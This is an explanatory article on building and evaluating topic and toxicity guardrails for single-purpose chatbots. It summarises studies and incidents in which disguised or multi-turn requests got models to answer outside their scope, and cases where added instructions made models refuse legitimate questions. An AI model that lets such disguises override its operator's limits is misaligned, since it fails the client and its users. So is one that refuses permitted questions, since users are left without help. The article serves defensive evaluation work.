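# Topic-relevance and toxicity classifiers as guardrails for domain-restricted chatbots: how they are built and evaluated

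## What does a guardrail classifier do in a chatbot built for one domain?

A guardrail classifier is a model, separate from a chatbot, that labels a user's message or the chatbot's answer so that the surrounding system can pass or block the text. Companies and public bodies use such classifiers with chatbots that have one job, such as tracing parcels or explaining benefits. Many of these chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it, so they can also write limericks, suggest a diagnosis or swear. The client, meaning the organisation that provides the chatbot, usually wants it to do only its one job.

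The two most important kinds of classifier here are topic-relevance classifiers, which check whether a message falls within the domain the client has set, and toxicity classifiers, which check whether text is abusive, hateful, threatening or otherwise harmful under a stated definition.

### The path of one message

Suppose a health ministry runs a chatbot that answers questions about health policy, such as who qualifies for which scheme, what it pays for, and how to claim money back. A user types, "Does the public scheme cover hearing aids for my mother, who is 71?"

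The message first goes to an input check, where two classifiers each score it from 0 to 1. One classifier gives high scores to off-topic messages (those outside the domain), and the other gives them to toxic messages. This message might score 0.03 for off-topic and 0.01 for toxicity. Both scores are far below the threshold at which the system blocks a message, so the message goes on to the chatbot.

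The chatbot drafts an answer from the user's message, the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which contains the client's standing instructions and usually states the domain. Many of these chatbots also receive passages from the client's documents. An output check then screens the draft before the user can read it, because the chatbot can give an unacceptable answer to a message that looks fine.

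The output classifier needs the conversation as well as the draft reply as input, because words that are inoffensive on their own can be offensive as a reply. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user wrote that women belong in the home and an unguarded chatbot replied, "They sure do."

The classifier supplies only a label, and the client decides what happens after a block. The system can send a fixed reply ("I can only help with questions about health policy") or hand the conversation to a person, and the same label can lead to different actions in different deployments.

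GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its own guidance, checks both the user's input and the chatbot's output. According to its developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the input check looks for problems such as attempts to jailbreak the system (to talk it out of its instructions), and the output check looks for personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. Each check is an additional call to a language model. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), the team decided to add the output check in July 2024, after testers trying to provoke failures exposed problems that the team did not think it could fix by rewording the prompt. The team compared using a separate call for each rule with using one call for all of them. Separate calls are more transparent and allow a different model for each rule, but they cost more and take longer.

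### Off-topic and toxic are separate properties

A message can have either property without the other, as these four invented messages to the ministry's chatbot show.

| | In-domain | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | "How long do I have to claim back a dental bill?" | "Write me a Python script that sorts a list of names." |
| **Toxic** | "You useless morons have lost my hearing-aid claim again." | "Everyone who supports that football club is vermin." |

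If the ministry used only a toxicity classifier, its chatbot would give free programming help, while a topic-relevance classifier alone would let through the insult about the claim because it concerns health policy. A client should think hardest about how to handle that insult, since the sender has a real problem that a fixed refusal would leave unsolved. Referring the message to a member of staff may be better.

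Xu and colleagues found little overlap between the two properties. They asked crowdworkers to hold conversations on politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and dating, then ran a toxicity classifier on the resulting 1,811 examples, of which it flagged 9.61%. People can talk about religion or drugs without abusing anybody, so a classifier trained to detect abuse is unlikely to flag those conversations.

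Their 2020 list named topics to avoid, including medical advice, whereas a client with one domain has a short list of topics to allow and treats everything else as off-topic. Whether a message is off-topic therefore depends more on the client than on the text. For a health ministry, medical advice is at the border of the domain, and somebody has to decide whether a question about a drug's side effects is on-topic. Definitions of toxicity vary too, but a message that insults a parcel firm's staff would generally also be an insult if sent to a ministry's staff.

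### Scores, thresholds and errors

Take 1,000 messages to the ministry's chatbot, 100 of them off-topic, and suppose the topic-relevance classifier produces these results at some threshold. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Actually off-topic | Actually in-domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| **Passed** | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 45 acceptable messages that the system blocked are false positives, and the 20 off-topic messages that it let through are false negatives. Raising the threshold makes the system block fewer messages, which turns some false positives into correct passes and some correct blocks into false negatives. Lowering it does the reverse.

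Precision is the share of blocked texts that were unacceptable, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of unacceptable texts that the system blocked, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the system blocked, 45 of 900, or 5%.

A supplier could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 5%, even though staff reading the blocked messages would find that more than a third of them (45 of 125) were legitimate. The false positive rate divides those 45 by all legitimate messages, while the staff's figure divides them by all blocked messages. The gap between the two figures depends on prevalence, the share of all traffic that is off-topic or toxic. Prevalence is 10% in this example, and precision falls when it is lower.

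F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. A classifier that blocked all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall and 10% precision, which gives an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. But F1 doesn't count the 855 messages that passed correctly, and it weighs precision and recall equally, even if one kind of error harms the client more than the other.

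### What the client stands to lose

False negatives are the errors that get news coverage. In January 2024 the parcel firm DPD switched off part of its support chatbot after a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, got it to swear at him, call DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" and criticise the company in a haiku. One post about it drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) also covered the episode for Fortune in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. DPD blamed an error after a system update and said the AI part of its chat had worked successfully for years.

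The DPD chatbot's swearing and its haiku are different failures. Toxicity classifiers can catch swearing easily, and Xu and colleagues found that existing ones already caught overt profanity readily in 2020. A haiku about bad deliveries may contain no offensive words, and it is still about parcels. To stop it, DPD would have needed a check on whether the request fit the chatbot's purpose, or a separate rule against disparaging the company.

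The Information reported that a user had got the chatbot on the clothing retailer Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that Sierra, whose software ran it, had apologised to Gap. According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said that somebody had been attacking the chatbots of more than a dozen of its clients, and that its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except this one because Gap's guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". If that is right, a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

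Off-topic answers can be harmful as well as embarrassing. AutoRabit sells tools to software developers, but when a reporter for The Information asked its website chatbot about psilocybin mushrooms, the chatbot recommended that first-time users take a smaller dose. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag that answer because its tone is courteous, even though the chatbot was giving drug advice on behalf of a software company.

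False positives go largely unreported, because most people who get a refusal just leave. Google warns developers that over-filtering can cause unintended harm and make an application less useful, and advises them to review cases where it may be happening. For example, someone might ask a health ministry's chatbot whether the scheme covers treatment for an overdose and get no answer because the word "overdose" raised the classifier's score.

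Neither classifier detects wrong answers within the domain. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply later for a bereavement refund, although no such policy existed. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal, which rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told him (University of Sydney, 2026). Because the answer was polite and about air fares, even perfect topic-relevance and toxicity classifiers would have passed it. Detecting the error requires comparing the answer with the airline's actual policy.

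### The two-stage design of 2020

The use of a separate classifier for unsafe language predates today's chatbots. Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research were already calling it "classic" in 2020. They described the two-stage design in full and evaluated it on open-domain chatbots, which were meant to chat about anything and were not restricted to a client's purpose.

In that design, a classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flags either, the system discards the reply and either sends a canned one ("I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say") or changes the subject to one picked at random from 1,087 safe topics. A second classifier can trigger the same response when it detects a sensitive topic. The researchers set its threshold at 0.55 for most topics and 0.7 for sexual content, aiming to catch enough sensitive conversations without flagging too many ordinary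 ones. It reached 87.62% precision and 88.50% recall on politics, but only 32.14% recall on sex and dating. The researchers suspected that recall was low there because the online forum posts in its training data were unlike the test conversations.

The test of the whole system used 180 dialogues in which crowdworkers had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. Human judges rated the next reply from each version. In a separate comparison, people chose between ordinary conversations with a guarded chatbot and ones with an unguarded chatbot.

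| Classifiers around the chatbot | Acceptable replies under provocation | Subject changes in ordinary chat | Share preferring it to the unguarded chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Topic | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Toxicity | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Toxicity and topic | 92.2% | 8.0% | 50% |
| Toxicity, with added training on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| The same, and topic | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

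Adding the topic classifier raised the share of acceptable replies each time, further evidence that the two classifiers detect different things. It also interrupted ordinary conversation about three times as often as the basic toxicity classifier did. On its own, it made the chatbot less appealing, and its preference figure of 37% is the only one in the table that differs significantly from an even split. This drop in appeal disappeared when both classifiers ran together, and the researchers could not explain why. Users of an open-domain chatbot may want to talk about politics, so the drop may not carry over to a ministry's chatbot.

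The toxicity classifier with added training led to more acceptable replies under provocation and fewer interruptions in ordinary chat. Better data can reduce both kinds of error, while moving a threshold only trades one for the other. However, the extra examples came from the same kind of crowdworker task as the test dialogues, which gave this classifier an advantage it would not have with users who behave differently.

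Xu and colleagues also tried removing the separate classifier at run time and training the chatbot to change the subject in cases a classifier would have flagged. This did not significantly reduce the chatbot's appeal, but the best such version gave acceptable replies to 78.3% of the provocations, against 87.2% for the basic two-stage system. They still thought the idea worth pursuing, partly because anyone who deploys a chatbot can remove a separate safety layer.

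### Airbnb's support assistant

Airbnb's customer support assistant, introduced in 2025, has reduced the number of contacts that need a human agent, the company's finance chief told Fortune (2026). PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) put the assistant's share at nearly 45% of customer inquiries in August. Analysts cited in November by Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) put it at about 40% of support issues in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before. At either share, even a low false positive rate in the guardrail classifiers would affect many customers.

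Weiping Peng, an engineer at Airbnb, outlined the defences of the company's customer support assistant in the abstract of a November talk at QCon San Francisco, *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026). Fixed rules strip out disguised or encoded text before any model processes the message. Classifiers then check both the user's message and the assistant's draft for jailbreaks, prompt injection (text that smuggles in instructions to the model) and harmful content. The system also takes repeat offences into account and removes blocked messages from the conversation history so that they cannot influence later replies. The assistant can trigger actions on a customer's account, so a failure could do more than damage the company's reputation.

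Airbnb's engineers run a classifier in shadow mode before letting it block anything. In this mode, it scores live user messages and the answers they get, but its labels have no effect. One such run revealed a configuration that would have blocked too many legitimate messages. If new attacks appear after launch, the engineers can block a text pattern or change the instructions to a model that does the checking, both of which are quicker than retraining.

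Peng's list includes no topic-relevance classifier, and the abstract gives no other method for keeping the assistant to the subject of travel.

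## Can the chatbot itself be told or trained to stay on topic?

A client can rely on the chatbot itself, instead of a topic-relevance classifier, to turn away off-topic messages. The easier way is to state the domain in the system prompt ("You answer questions about health policy. Politely decline anything else."). A client with access to the model itself can also fine-tune it by training it further on examples of messages to answer and messages to refuse.

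If the chatbot itself handles off-topic messages, users don't have to wait for a second model to score what they write. The chatbot has the whole conversation as input, so it can interpret "And for my mother?" as a follow-up about hearing aids. It can also answer part of a message and decline the rest, while a classifier usually gives the whole message one label. Engineers maintain one model instead of two.

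A system prompt is only more text in the model's input, so a long or insistent message from the user can outweigh it. Fine-tuning may be harder to override, but the client has to repeat it whenever the domain changes or a new model replaces the old one. Neither method produces a score with a threshold the client can adjust. If the chatbot refuses too many legitimate questions, the client has to reword the prompt or retrain the model, then test everything again.

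In 2020, Xu and colleagues found that a chatbot they had trained to be cautious did worse than their two-stage system. Today's models follow instructions far better than theirs did, so newer measurements matter more.

### OffTopicEval

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) turned each model they tested into 21 single-purpose chatbots by giving it 21 different system prompts. One chatbot, BankHelper, explains how to check a balance or activate a card. The prompts were long and explicit. BankHelper's prompt specified its role, what it may and must not do, how to resist manipulation, and a stock reply for anything outside its scope, and it included sample exchanges.

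Each chatbot then received three kinds of message:

- **In-domain questions.** GPT-5 wrote 50 for each chatbot, and the researchers replaced any that their three annotators did not all accept as in-domain.
- **Plain off-topic questions.** These were 3,351 short exam questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from virology to accounting. Every chatbot got the same ones.
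- **Disguised off-topic questions.** A language model rewrote the exam questions for each chatbot so that they looked like part of its ordinary work but still asked for the same answer.

The English, Chinese and Hindi versions together come to more than 220,000 messages per model. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) and six closed models, which they tested only in English.

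The overall score is a harmonic mean, like F1. If A is the percentage of in-domain questions that the chatbot accepts and R is the percentage of off-topic questions that it refuses, then

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R), where R = (R_plain + R_disguised) / 2

Qwen-3 235B, a large Chinese open-weight model, accepted 99.05% of in-domain questions in English. It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of the disguised ones, so:

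R = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01

score = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) ≈ 77.77

The disguised questions account for nearly all of the shortfall. On plain questions alone, the same formula would give 99.2.

Here are the English results for some of the models, in percent. The number in an open-weight model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
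|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 | 73.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
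| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated remain "highly operationally unsafe". This fairly describes most of the open-weight models, but the best closed models of 2025 did well even on disguised questions. However, the researchers got GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer off-topic coding requests by disguising them further, so a determined user may still get off-topic answers from a model with a high score.

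A single score can also hide the kind of error that matters most to a client. Mistral 24B outscored Qwen-3 235B, but it refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions. Qwen would be a much better choice for a client whose users rarely try to trick the chatbot.

The paper also reports that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes models worse at staying on topic. Qwen-3 models averaged 58.09 in English without reasoning and 44.17 with it. But reasoning raised the 30B model's score from 65.10 to 88.64, well above Mistral's, and the 4B model's from 50.92 to 78.74. The researchers used a separately released reasoning version only for these two sizes, so these gains may reflect how developers trained each version more than reasoning itself.

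The models generally refused disguised questions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 235B refused 39.62% in Chinese and 61.57% in Hindi. Translation may have made some of the disguises less effective. Some published scores in these languages need checking against the formula. For example, Gemma-3 12B's Chinese score is listed as 13.90, but applying the formula to its acceptance and refusal rates gives about 39.

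### How far exam questions stand in for customers

Lei and colleagues used multiple-choice exam questions, on subjects such as virology, as off-topic messages because they are varied and have definite answers. Few people ask a bank's chatbot such questions. The in-domain questions were also multiple-choice, so the format alone did not show which questions were off-topic. But the researchers used a small model to remove exam questions that seemed relevant to a chatbot's domain, and they kept only in-domain questions on which all three annotators agreed. This left few borderline messages, like the earlier example about a drug's side effects, which cause a real client the most trouble.

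The score also weights disguised and plain questions equally. Disguised questions may be a tiny share of live traffic, or a large share during an attack, so a client should weight the two refusal rates by the mix it expects.

Lei and colleagues defend testing with harmless questions by arguing that a chatbot that answers any forbidden question is out of its developer's control. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results are some evidence against this. It refused 78% of the disguised questions but only 8% of the plain ones, so it was evidently able to refuse. It may have judged the plain questions harmless enough to answer and the disguised ones suspicious because they were strange and elaborate. If so, a client can learn little from the 8% refusal rate about how it would handle a request to move money.

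After a chatbot answers one off-topic question, it can become much less likely to refuse others. The researchers let a human-resources chatbot answer one disguised off-topic question, then sent it more off-topic questions. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% for plain questions and from 68.92% to 2.79% for disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused almost all plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.92% to 29.17%.

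### Better prompts and reminders

The wording of the system prompt makes a large difference. When Lei and colleagues gave Llama-3.3 70B only the first of eight sections of each system prompt, it refused 18.38% of plain off-topic questions. It refused 32.55% with four sections and 73.45% with five. The fifth section of BankHelper's prompt covers resisting manipulation. Refusals peaked at 84.64% with six sections and fell to 70.69% with all eight. Mistral 24B became much stricter as its prompt grew, but the share of in-domain questions it accepted fell from 90.57% to 71.73%.

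The researchers also tried adding text after the user's message, on the theory that the message had weakened the system prompt's influence on the model. In one version, they told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. In the other, they asked it to restate the user's query in its shortest form before dealing with it. The table gives the overall English scores, and its last column shows how the system-prompt reminder affected legitimate questions.

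| Model | Score with no addition | Score with query restated | Score with system-prompt reminder | In-domain accepted, before and after reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.93 | 77.25 | 94.99 | 99.62 → 98.29 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.10 | 83.20 | 91.86 | 84.57 → 86.19 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 92.17 | 91.89 | 99.05 → 98.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 83.57 | 71.44 | 96.67 → 56.57 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.92 | 57.50 | 51.19 | 73.71 → 37.14 |

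Adding one instruction did more to keep Llama on topic than any choice of system prompt, with almost no effect on legitimate users. The same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than 40% of legitimate questions. In Hindi, it cut Mistral 24B's acceptance of in-domain questions from 66.57% to 18.57%. A client would have to test the instruction on its own model and in each language its users write in.

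It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the reminder itself, because both additions also told the model to decide whether to respond and to begin its reply with "[Yes]" or "[No]". Making the chatbot classify the message before it says anything else could help on its own.

### Newer models and mixed requests

In *Compass* (2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 5,920 queries from eight industries. The models handled over 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of prohibited requests written to get around the client's rules. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues tested leading models on 300 client-style policies from 30 business domains. The models followed these policies much less well over several turns with an adversarial user.

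Ordinary users can also cause trouble by asking for two things at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that may describe products but must not give personal medical advice. Someone with diabetes asks which lunch option would suit them. The chatbot should describe the food and leave out the health advice, so refusing outright is as much an error as answering in full.

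To test this, the researchers generated 30 fictional companies with 882 rules between them and put each company's rules in a system prompt. They wrote 900 queries that each involved at least two rules, and specified in advance what each answer had to include and avoid. Five models also answered versions that involved only one rule. Their error rates were 2–4% on the single-rule versions and 16–49% on the combined ones. Length does not seem to explain the gap, since the longest combined queries produced about as many errors as the shortest.

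Many of the rules concerned things other than topic, such as checking a customer's identity first. The 364 queries in which the chatbot had to answer one part and omit another were the closest to topic restriction. GPT-5.5 erred on 13% of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 46%. An automatic judge marked the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests it missed about 30% of the errors, so the true rates may be higher.

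Liu and colleagues built their queries to expose failures, so these figures don't estimate error rates in everyday traffic. In a smaller comparison, the error rate was 4% on queries that a model wrote directly from the rules and 32% on queries from their full method. A set of 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, labelled by people, is better evidence that the problem matters in practice. Nearly half (47.6%) involved more than one rule, and these went wrong about three times as often as the rest. The researchers also put 90 of their constructed queries to the public chatbots of three American cities, Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the answers incorrect.

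A topic-relevance classifier that can only pass or block messages would not solve the lunch problem. If it blocks the message, the customer learns nothing about the food, and if it passes the message, only the chatbot can keep the reply on topic.

### Training a model to refuse

A team at IBM compared the main ways of restricting a model to chosen tasks. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, used small models of 2023–24, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and drew on public collections of tasks such as summarising news or judging whether a film review is positive. They labelled some kinds of task as allowed and others as rejected, then tried these methods:

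- **Prompting.** The system prompt names the allowed tasks and tells the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on correct answers to allowed requests and on that same refusal for rejected ones.
- **Preference training.** The model trains on pairs of replies. For an allowed request the answer is the better of the pair, and for a rejected request the refusal is. The researchers used a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).
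- **A probe.** The model stays as it is. A small separate network reads its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a message, and decides whether to accept the message.
- **Circuit Breakers.** Training alters the model's activations on rejected requests so much that it can no longer produce a sensible answer.

Circuit Breakers, which other researchers had designed for dangerous requests, minimises two quantities. The model's activations on a message are h before training and h′ afterwards.

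allowed request: ‖h − h′‖²

rejected request: max(0, cos(h, h′))

The first keeps the activations for allowed requests where they were. The second reaches zero when the old and new activations are at right angles, so that little of the original processing remains. The output is then often gibberish. For example, one model asked to write a letter to its younger self produced "words words TV, words TV". A client using this method would need to detect the gibberish and replace it with a refusal.

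In one experiment with Mistral 7B, the allowed tasks were six kinds of language work, such as summarising and writing stories, and the rejected examples were all mathematics or programming. The researchers then added kinds of requests that were not in the training data, such as recipes.

| Method | Allowed requests refused | Maths and programming refused | Unseen kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
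| Prompting | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The fine-tuned chatbot refused 95% of off-topic requests of the kinds it had trained on, but only 28% of new kinds, fewer than the same model with only a prompt. A client that tested it only on the trained kinds would overestimate how well it stays on topic. When the researchers instead allowed maths and programming and rejected the six kinds of language work, the fine-tuned model refused 52% of unseen kinds. That comparison alone doesn't show that training on more kinds of rejected request helped, because the allowed tasks had changed too.

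Yunis and colleagues tested variety more directly by spreading a fixed total of 2,048 rejected examples over increasingly many kinds of task. Circuit Breakers generally rejected unseen requests better than supervised fine-tuning did when the examples covered few kinds of task, but fine-tuning became much stronger when they covered many. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128. A client with a limited budget should therefore prioritize collecting many kinds of off-topic request over many examples of each.

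The researchers advise starting with supervised fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get, because Circuit Breakers is difficult to tune and small changes in the length of training can ruin it. Prompting and fine-tuning did poorly against users who tried to get around the restrictions. The probe and Circuit Breakers held up better, though no method came close to stopping every attempt.

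The probe is a topic-relevance classifier that uses the chatbot's own internal processing. It adds little computation and can provide an adjustable score, but it needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet don't usually give. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a newer method that also uses a model's internal processing to recognise out-of-domain requests, without fine-tuning or labelled off-topic examples.

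Fine-tuning can also make a model perform worse. When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples from ten chatbots' domains, Gemma-3 27B's score fell from 63.78 to 58.20 and Qwen-3 4B's fell from 50.92 to 8.89. Qwen's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions dropped from 59.57% to 2.91%. The in-domain answers in the training data came from the same models running without a system prompt, which may have trained them to follow system prompts less closely.

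### Distractions in the middle of a conversation

An earlier project at NVIDIA had more success with fine-tuning, using whole conversations. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) had language models write 1,080 conversations between a user and a chatbot in nine domains, including banking, health and travel. For each conversation, a model then wrote five off-topic messages, called "distractors", to insert after particular chatbot replies. For instance, after the chatbot confirmed a flight booking, the user might ask how to get a pilot's licence. The fine-tuned model learned to refuse the distractors and keep responding to on-topic messages.

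The researchers kept banking conversations out of the training data and used them for testing. On distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo, their fine-tuned 43-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.993, against 0.815 for GPT-4 Turbo itself. They also asked two experts to write distractors for 20 of the banking conversations. On these, the fine-tuned model's F1 fell to 0.840 and GPT-4 Turbo's to 0.675, and GPT-4 Turbo missed nearly half of the distractors. The experts' distractors were closer to the subject of the conversation. When a customer was closing an account, for example, a model's distractor asked about trends in digital payments, whereas an expert's asked how many transactions were still pending. A high score on machine-written distractors is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will stay on topic with real customers.

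General-purpose models also engaged with distractors more often as conversations went on. Mixtral, an open-weight model, engaged with 26% of them at the first turn and 52% at the ninth. The rate for NVIDIA's own model rose from 22% to 86% without the fine-tuning, and from 0% to 2% with it.

Sreedhar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo the conversations with the experts' distractors and asked it only whether the last message respected the scenario. Its F1 rose from 0.675 to 0.727 and its recall from 52.5% to 57.6%, so it recognised off-topic messages somewhat better as a classifier than as a chatbot. The prompt also told it to think step by step, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers considered the extra step too slow for many real chatbots and preferred to train the chatbot itself. Small classifiers that answer much faster than GPT-4 Turbo did are now available, which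 weakens that objection.

### Using a classifier with a scoped chatbot

How much a classifier adds depends on how well the chatbot already refuses off-topic questions. The topic-relevance classifier in the ministry example caught 80 of 100 off-topic messages and wrongly blocked 45 of 900 legitimate ones. We can estimate what it would add by assuming that it screens messages for a chatbot with the refusal rates measured in OffTopicEval for plain questions, and that the two make their mistakes independently.

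| Chatbot | Off-topic messages answered, of 100 | Legitimate messages refused, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B alone | 30 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B with classifier | 6 | 48 |
| GPT-5 alone | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5 with classifier | Fewer than 1 | 53 |

With Llama, the classifier stops 24 off-topic answers but causes 45 more refusals of legitimate messages, which a client might accept. With GPT-5, it causes the same number of extra refusals but stops only about one off-topic answer. A client using GPT-5 would do better to raise the threshold until the classifier blocks only messages that are almost certainly off-topic, and to let the chatbot handle mixed requests.

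The case for a classifier is stronger with disguised requests, since GPT-5 answered more than a third of them. But the assumption that the two models make mistakes independently is weakest there, because a message written to look like a banking question could fool both. Checking the draft answer as well as the message helps, because a successful answer to a disguised request for a Python script still contains the script.

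A client could also use the classifier's score to decide when to add a reminder of the system prompt. Lei and colleagues added theirs to every message, which is why some chatbots failed to answer so many legitimate questions. If the client added it only to messages with a middling score, most users would never be affected, and the chatbot might still answer a wrongly flagged question.

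## How is a topic-relevance classifier built?

Every topic-relevance classifier compares a message with some representation of the client's domain, which can be the system prompt, a set of example questions, or parameters that a model has learned from labelled messages. The designs that need the least compute measure how similar two texts are, and those that need the most ask a large language model whether the message is on topic.

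### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system blocks a message if its similarity to the domain is too low. Nobody has to label examples or train anything.

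*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that retrieves passages from its railway documents, computes the cosine similarity between the question and each passage, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. It then compares its draft answer with the passages in the same way and rejects the draft if the average is below 0.5. The documents define the domain, so a legitimate question about something they don't cover can look off-topic. The two thresholds may not suit another system, because similarity scores for unrelated texts vary between embedding models.

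Similarity works well for messages far outside the domain but badly for those near its border. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCOPE* by applying cosine scoring to the activations of Llama-2 7B, a language model. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random off-topic text a higher off-topic score than a random in-domain one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. With film reviews as the domain and sentences from a translation collection as off-topic text, the ROC-AUC was 0.996. With 38 kinds of banking request as the domain and 39 other kinds as off-topic, it was 0.418, worse than guessing. Questions about exchange rates and lost cards are both about banking, so similarity can't be used to tell which of them a particular bank's chatbot is supposed to answer.

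### Comparing with example questions

Users' questions seldom resemble a system prompt, so it often makes more sense to compare a message with other messages than with the prompt. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores examples of in-domain and off-topic messages and gives a new message the label that most of its closest examples have.

A centroid classifier can work with in-domain examples alone. It averages their embeddings, e₁ to e_N, into a single point C and blocks a message with embedding q if the two are not similar enough:

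C = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

block if cos(q, C) < T

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built a topic-relevance classifier for a Japanese chatbot about export control, the rules on which goods and technology may leave the country. They had only 86 in-domain questions, all written by an expert, so they added 86 off-topic ones and chose the value of T that classified the most questions correctly. For comparison, they used the same questions to train a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of points.

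The researchers then tried to get off-topic questions past both filters by adding one to five random export-control terms to the start of each question. The centroid filter withstood this better than the SVM, especially with embeddings from a model of the Gemma 2 family. The SVM may have learned to treat trade vocabulary as a sign that a question is legitimate. But the test measured only how often each filter refused off-topic questions, because the researchers had used all 86 legitimate questions for training. A filter that refused everything would therefore have got a perfect score.

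Comparing a question with the centroid, or average embedding, of the example questions suits a narrow domain. A health ministry's users ask about dental bills, hearing aids and how to complain, and the average of those questions' embeddings may not be close to any of them. Comparing a question with its nearest neighbours among the examples avoids that problem but can block a legitimate question that is unlike any of the examples.

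### Training a classifier for one domain

A client with enough labelled messages can train a classifier on them. The simplest kind, logistic regression, computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the message in numerical form, w and b are learned from the examples, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The numbers in x can be word counts, an embedding or, as in the probe that Yunis and colleagues tested, the chatbot's own activations. A costlier version fine-tunes a whole small language model, such as RoBERTa, to produce the label.

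Training a classifier helps most with requests near the border of the chatbot's domain. On the banking requests for which cosine scoring was worse than guessing, Li and colleagues' logistic classifier, which used Llama-2's activations, had a ROC-AUC of 0.958. At a threshold that caught 95% of the off-topic requests, it blocked 18% of the in-domain ones, while cosine scoring blocked nearly all of them. The trained classifier had the advantage of learning from off-topic examples, and it may do worse on kinds of off-topic requests absent from its training data.

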